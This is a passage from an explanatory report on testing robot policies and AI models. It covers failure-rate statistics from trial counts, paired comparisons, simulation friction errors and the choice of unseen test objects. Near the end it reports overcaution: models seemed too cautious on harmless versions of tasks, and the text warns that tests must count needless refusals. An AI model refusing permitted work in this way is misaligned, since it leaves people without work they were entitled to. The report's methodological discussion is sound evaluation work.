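If a robot completes every trial without failing, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate. This works well above about 30 trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials with no failures, or 473 with one. The testers also have to fix the number of trials beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if they keep going until the record looks good enough.

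A busy robot needs a failure rate much lower than 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or three weeks of nonstop testing at one minute per trial.

Small samples also make comparisons difficult. Liu and colleagues also tested two policies on a real arm, with ten trials for each task and set-up. With an upright mirror, π0.5's successes at turning over a bracket fell from nine to seven, which could easily be chance. With a mirrored tabletop, its successes at stacking blocks fell from eight to zero, which is very unlikely to be chance.

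Matched pairs make the same number of trials more informative, because pairs with equal outcomes drop out of the comparison. With two panels, WALL-OSS failed with the mirrors but not the plain panels in 25 pairs, and the reverse happened in two. If mirrors and plain panels were equally likely to cause failure, a split at least that uneven would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. With one panel, the split was 9 to 4, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 27% of the time.

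These calculations assume that the trials are independent. The 120 pairs in each comparison come from only 40 layouts, with three seeds each, so they contain less information than 120 different layouts would. Similarly, 299 lifts of the same carton show only that the robot can lift that carton.

### Friction and contact in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, with the true mass and friction known for each. But it can model contact inaccurately, and contact determines whether a grip holds. In Kang and colleagues' humanoid tests, for example, the basic policy failed far more often with a real 4 kg box than with a simulated one.

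Many simulators use a single friction coefficient for each pair of surfaces, but real objects often slide more easily once they have started to move. With a coefficient of 0.5 at rest and 0.4 when sliding, two fingers need to press with about 12 newtons each to hold the 1 kg object from the earlier example, but about 15 to stop it once it slips. A robot that reacts to a slip by tightening its grip to 13 newtons would therefore keep hold of the object in a simulator that uses 0.5 throughout, but drop it in reality. Simulators also tend to treat objects as rigid, so they don't show cardboard bending under a finger or peeling away from a suction cup.

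Developers often vary the friction coefficient randomly in simulated tests. This helps if the simulator has the wrong value, but not if it leaves out the effect altogether. Learned world models are no substitute, because they can show a missed grasp as a success, as *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) explains.

Some results from simulation carry over to the real world. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) cites a robot from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality without adjustments. Lee adds that many other tasks transfer less well. *RealityBench* (2026) compared vision-language models on simulated images and real photographs of physical work, and the models' ranking was similar on both. Simulation is therefore more reliable for comparing how well models interpret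 a scene than for measuring how often a grip fails.

Simulated trials can also fail to predict how a model will behave near a real person. In *LEASH* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks with a person nearby in simulation. They were more cautious on the physical robot, where they declined both such tasks without moving the arm.

It makes sense to search for failures in simulation and then measure how often they happen on the real robot. If simulated cartons start to slip when the friction coefficient falls below 0.3, testers can buy or make real surfaces with coefficients above and below that value and run most of their trials with them.

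### Choosing cases the robot has not seen

A model can do well in a test because its training included the same objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one precaution. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only its notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

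New rooms and lighting test whether a robot copes with a new appearance. To test its estimates of hidden properties, testers also need objects whose weight doesn't match what the robot may have learned to expect from their appearance, such as a large carton of foam, a small carton of metal parts and a familiar product box with something else inside. They should keep some objects out of the training data entirely, because the model may have learned the weight of a familiar drill and recognize the drill in a new photograph. They should also assign weights to the cartons at random, and the person who starts each trial should not know which cartons are heavy, so that they don't place those more carefully.

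Some test cartons should weigh slightly less than the payload limit and others slightly more, because a robot that can tell 2 kg from 30 kg may still confuse 9 kg with 11 kg. The failure rate on these deliberately difficult cases doesn't apply to ordinary work, so testers need a second set of cartons drawn at random from the loads the warehouse receives.

The test must also count unnecessary refusals, or a robot that never lifts anything would get a perfect score. Alt included harmless versions of the tasks for this reason, and the safest models seemed too cautious on them. *SafeStage* keeps a task only if the robot can complete it safely. If the task involves a 30 kg carton and an arm rated for 10 kg, the test must therefore accept a call for help as a correct result.

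Once developers have adjusted a policy to fix its failures on a set of test cartons, a good score on that set no longer shows how the policy will do with other cartons. The final test therefore needs cartons that the developers have never used.
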